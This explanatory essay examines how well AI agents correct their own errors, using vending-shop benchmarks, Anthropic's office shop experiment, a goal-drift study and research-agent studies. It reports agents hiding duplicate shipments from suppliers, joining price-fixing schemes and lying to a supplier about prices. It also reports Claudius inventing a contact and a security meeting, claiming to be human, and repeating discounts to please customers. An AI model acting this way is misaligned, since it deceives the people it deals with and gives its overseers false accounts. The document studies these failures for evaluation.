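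Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* extends the simulation to a full year and scores only the final bank balance. Some suppliers now try to cheat the agent, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. The agent also has better tools for notes and reminders. These are rounded average balances from September 2026, based on five or six runs per model:

| Model | Average balance after a year |
|---|---|
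| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,400 |
| Grok 4.3 | $35 |

According to Andon Labs, the best models tend to use their tools at a steady rate all year and show no decline in performance. In the first version, every model on average stopped selling before its run ended, so the best agents now seem much less likely to give up. The two versions have different rules, so their scores can't be compared directly. The best agents still make far less money than a good strategy could. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, roughly four times Astra's balance.

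An agent may also reach a higher balance by making fewer mistakes or negotiating harder, without having become better at correcting itself. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer test in which agents run vending businesses, makes the general point that final results reveal little about why an agent succeeded. Opus 5.5 made less money than Opus 5, so newer models don't always score higher.

Some of the agents' consistent behaviour was dishonest. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Grok 4.7 received duplicate shipments by mistake and wrote itself a policy of hiding them from suppliers. Like a false lesson in memory, this note could make the agent repeat the dishonest choice.

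In a version of the test where several agents compete, Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing schemes in all six of its games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time, but it did lie to suppliers. In one run it multiplied the prices it had paid its previous distributor by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the distributor had charged those lower amounts. Thinking before acting seems to have kept Opus 5.5 out of price-fixing, but it didn't lead the model to apply the same standard of honesty to its suppliers.

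### A real shop in an office

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, called Claudius, chose the stock and prices, kept notes, and talked to customers through the office messaging system. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge. The shop lost money, and Anthropic found that Claudius didn't reliably learn from its mistakes.

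| Mistake | Who pointed it out | What Claudius did next |
|---|---|---|
| It gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers | An employee | Announced an end to discount codes, then offered them again within days |
| It charged $3 for a drink that was free in the fridge next to it | A customer | Kept selling it at $3 |
| It described a conversation with a restocking contact who didn't exist | An Andon Labs employee | Threatened to find another restocking service |

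The discounts are the clearest case of an agent that recognised an error and then repeated it. Claudius called the employee's criticism an excellent point and produced a reasonable plan. A researcher who scored only that conversation would have counted it as a successful correction. Within days, Claudius was offering discounts again, probably because customers kept asking for them and Claude's training made it eager to please. Unless Claudius looked up its plan, nothing in those conversations would have countered the pressure to agree.

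Anthropic suggested that stronger prompts and "structured reflection on its business success" might help. Claudius had already thought about the discounts and reached the right conclusion, so more of the same reflection wouldn't have been enough. But the changes might have worked if they had reminded Claudius of its earlier decision whenever a customer asked for a discount.

Another episode shows how an agent can recover without correcting its beliefs. After inventing the restocking contact, Claudius began claiming to be a person. On the morning of 1 April it told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, and Claudius repeatedly tried to email Anthropic's security team.

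Claudius then realized that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes recorded a meeting, which never took place, where the security team explained that someone had altered it to believe it was human as a joke. Claudius gave employees this explanation and went back to normal. People had pointed out the contradiction, and the date made a prank plausible, but Claudius invented the explanation itself. Its account of events became more consistent but was still false. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode or exactly how Claudius recovered.

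### A manager, better tools and fixed procedures

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which newer Claude models ran the shop and its new branches in New York and London. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic had changed several things:

- It gave Claudius a customer database, a web browser, reminders and a stock list that always showed what each item had cost.
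- It told Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering a request for a new product.
- It added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to set targets and approve financial decisions.
- It gave the work of designing and ordering custom clothing to a third agent.

The supervising agent, Seymour Cash, is a test of whether one model can correct another. Under its supervision, discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Seymour Cash approved roughly 89% of requests to treat customers leniently. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each of these gave up the full price of an item, whereas a discount gave up only part of it. The two agents also sometimes spent the night messaging each other about "eternal transcendence".

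Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable in spite of Seymour Cash, and attributes the agent's weaknesses to the fact that it ran on the same model as Claudius. Seymour Cash, which reviewed Claudius's work, shared its misconceptions and its tendency to please customers. The manager's rules worked where they were specific, as with discounts, but customers then received refunds and credits instead, so a review that counted only discounts would have judged the rules a success.

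Anthropic considers the required checks among the most effective changes. Claudius had previously answered requests with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. After it began to look up both first, its prices rose and its delivery estimates got longer, but they were more realistic. The checks corrected Claudius before it made an error, and most of that correction came from the environment, because Claudius had to collect facts about the product before making a promise. The checks also applied to every new request, so Claudius didn't have to remember a lesson from an earlier one.

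This evidence can't show how much each change contributed, because Anthropic upgraded the model, the tools and the prompts over the same months, and its employees were getting tired of pressing for discounts. The manager clearly failed to restrain refunds, and that result is easier to interpret because it happened despite all the improvements.

People still had to make some of the most important corrections. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents approved it. They cancelled it only when another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius also tried to hire an employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. It withdrew the offer after someone pointed out that it had no authority to hire anyone. Rereading the conversation would probably not have revealed either problem,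 because nothing the agents had written contained the missing fact.

Anthropic also let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test the shop in their newsroom, with one agent running the kiosk and another acting as chief executive. Futurism reports that the agents started with $1,000 and ended in financial ruin after buying a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. The reporters were trying to trick the agents, so the result isn't typical of ordinary customers, but it shows that adding a chief executive didn't make the business secure.

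### Keeping to a goal under pressure

Claudius's return to discounts resembles goal drift, an agent's tendency to move away from its original goal over time. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured drift in a simulated investment fund. They told an agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the emissions of the companies it invested in. They showed it news articles and emails from colleagues and investors that favoured the other goal, but never directly ordered it to switch.

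Each company fitted one goal or the other, so the researchers could measure drift from what the agent bought and didn't have to rely on its own account of its goal. They compared the share of its budget that it invested in line with its goal, with and without the pressure:

drift = share without pressure − share under pressure

If the agent invests 80% of its budget in low-emission companies without pressure and 60% under pressure, its drift is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. Arike and colleagues counted negative differences as zero before averaging across 20 runs, so chance alone produces some apparent drift. If differences of +0.1 and −0.1 were equally common, an agent with no tendency to drift would still score 0.05.

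The scores were much larger than that. With a prompt that only stated the goal, four models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when their goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. A stronger prompt, with the phrase "one and only goal" and an instruction to ignore the other goal, significantly reduced drift in every case. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

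Some of the drift under the weaker prompt may have been reasonable. A human fund manager whose investors complained about returns might conclude that they care about profit after all. The stronger prompt removes that doubt. It also instructs the agent to use its whole budget. Because unspent money was scored as drift, part of the improvement may have come from the agent spending more.

The stronger prompt was in place from the start, so the result is about preventing drift rather than reversing it. Another version of the experiment comes closer to testing recovery. The agent had to pursue profit temporarily, for example until the fund reached $5 billion, and then return to reducing emissions. It had to check the fund's value with a tool to find out when to switch. The longer the profit phase lasted, the more the agents drifted afterward.

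Arike and colleagues connect drift with pattern-matching, which became stronger as the context grew. An agent that has bought oil companies for eight quarters has a long record of those purchases in its context and may continue the pattern. A self-review would start from the same record. Agents in the two-phase version still drifted, even though their instructions from the start were to sell their high-emission shares in the second phase. Because this was an advance instruction rather than a review of what the agent had done, the result leaves open whether a self-review would work better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) also concludes that pressure from the context can undermine an agent's goals.

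### When people step in on research tasks

Research and programming provide different evidence because a skilled person is often watching the agent. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's researchers used coding agents from January to August 2026. The agents' success rates generally rose, but more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

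A success rate that counts tasks completed with help doesn't show how often agents would succeed alone. If agents complete 70 out of 100 such tasks and people step in on 40 of the 70, the agents have completed only 30 unaided, although they might have finished some of the other 40 without help. People also don't always step in to correct the agent, since a researcher may answer a question or change their mind about what they want. OpenAI used an AI agent to classify the tasks and left out those with uncertain outcomes, so the share is approximate.

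Models may still have become better at recovering on their own. In its 2025 paper on time horizons, METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, says that they can complete longer tasks partly because they recover better from mistakes. People may give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, so interventions could stay common even though the agents correct more of their own errors. OpenAI reports that its researchers gave agents longer and more complex tasks during the year.

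Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, studied what agents do when nobody steps in. They gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The researchers who wrote those papers graded the results. The agents completed all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the research questions.

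Engineering gives an agent frequent feedback, because a program that crashes has to be fixed before the work can continue. A weak experiment can run without errors and still fail to answer the question, so the agent has to notice the weakness itself. The agents had six days to review their work, but whatever review they did wasn't enough to produce a good answer. People judged that the agents had fallen short only after the work was over.

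Two papers are too few to show how often this happens, and authors may favour approaches like their own. Poor results also don't show whether the agents missed the faults or saw them and couldn't fix them. Researchers could find out by having each agent list the weaknesses of its work before the authors grade it. An agent that listed the same weaknesses as the authors would need help fixing them, while more time for self-review would probably help little if the lists differed.
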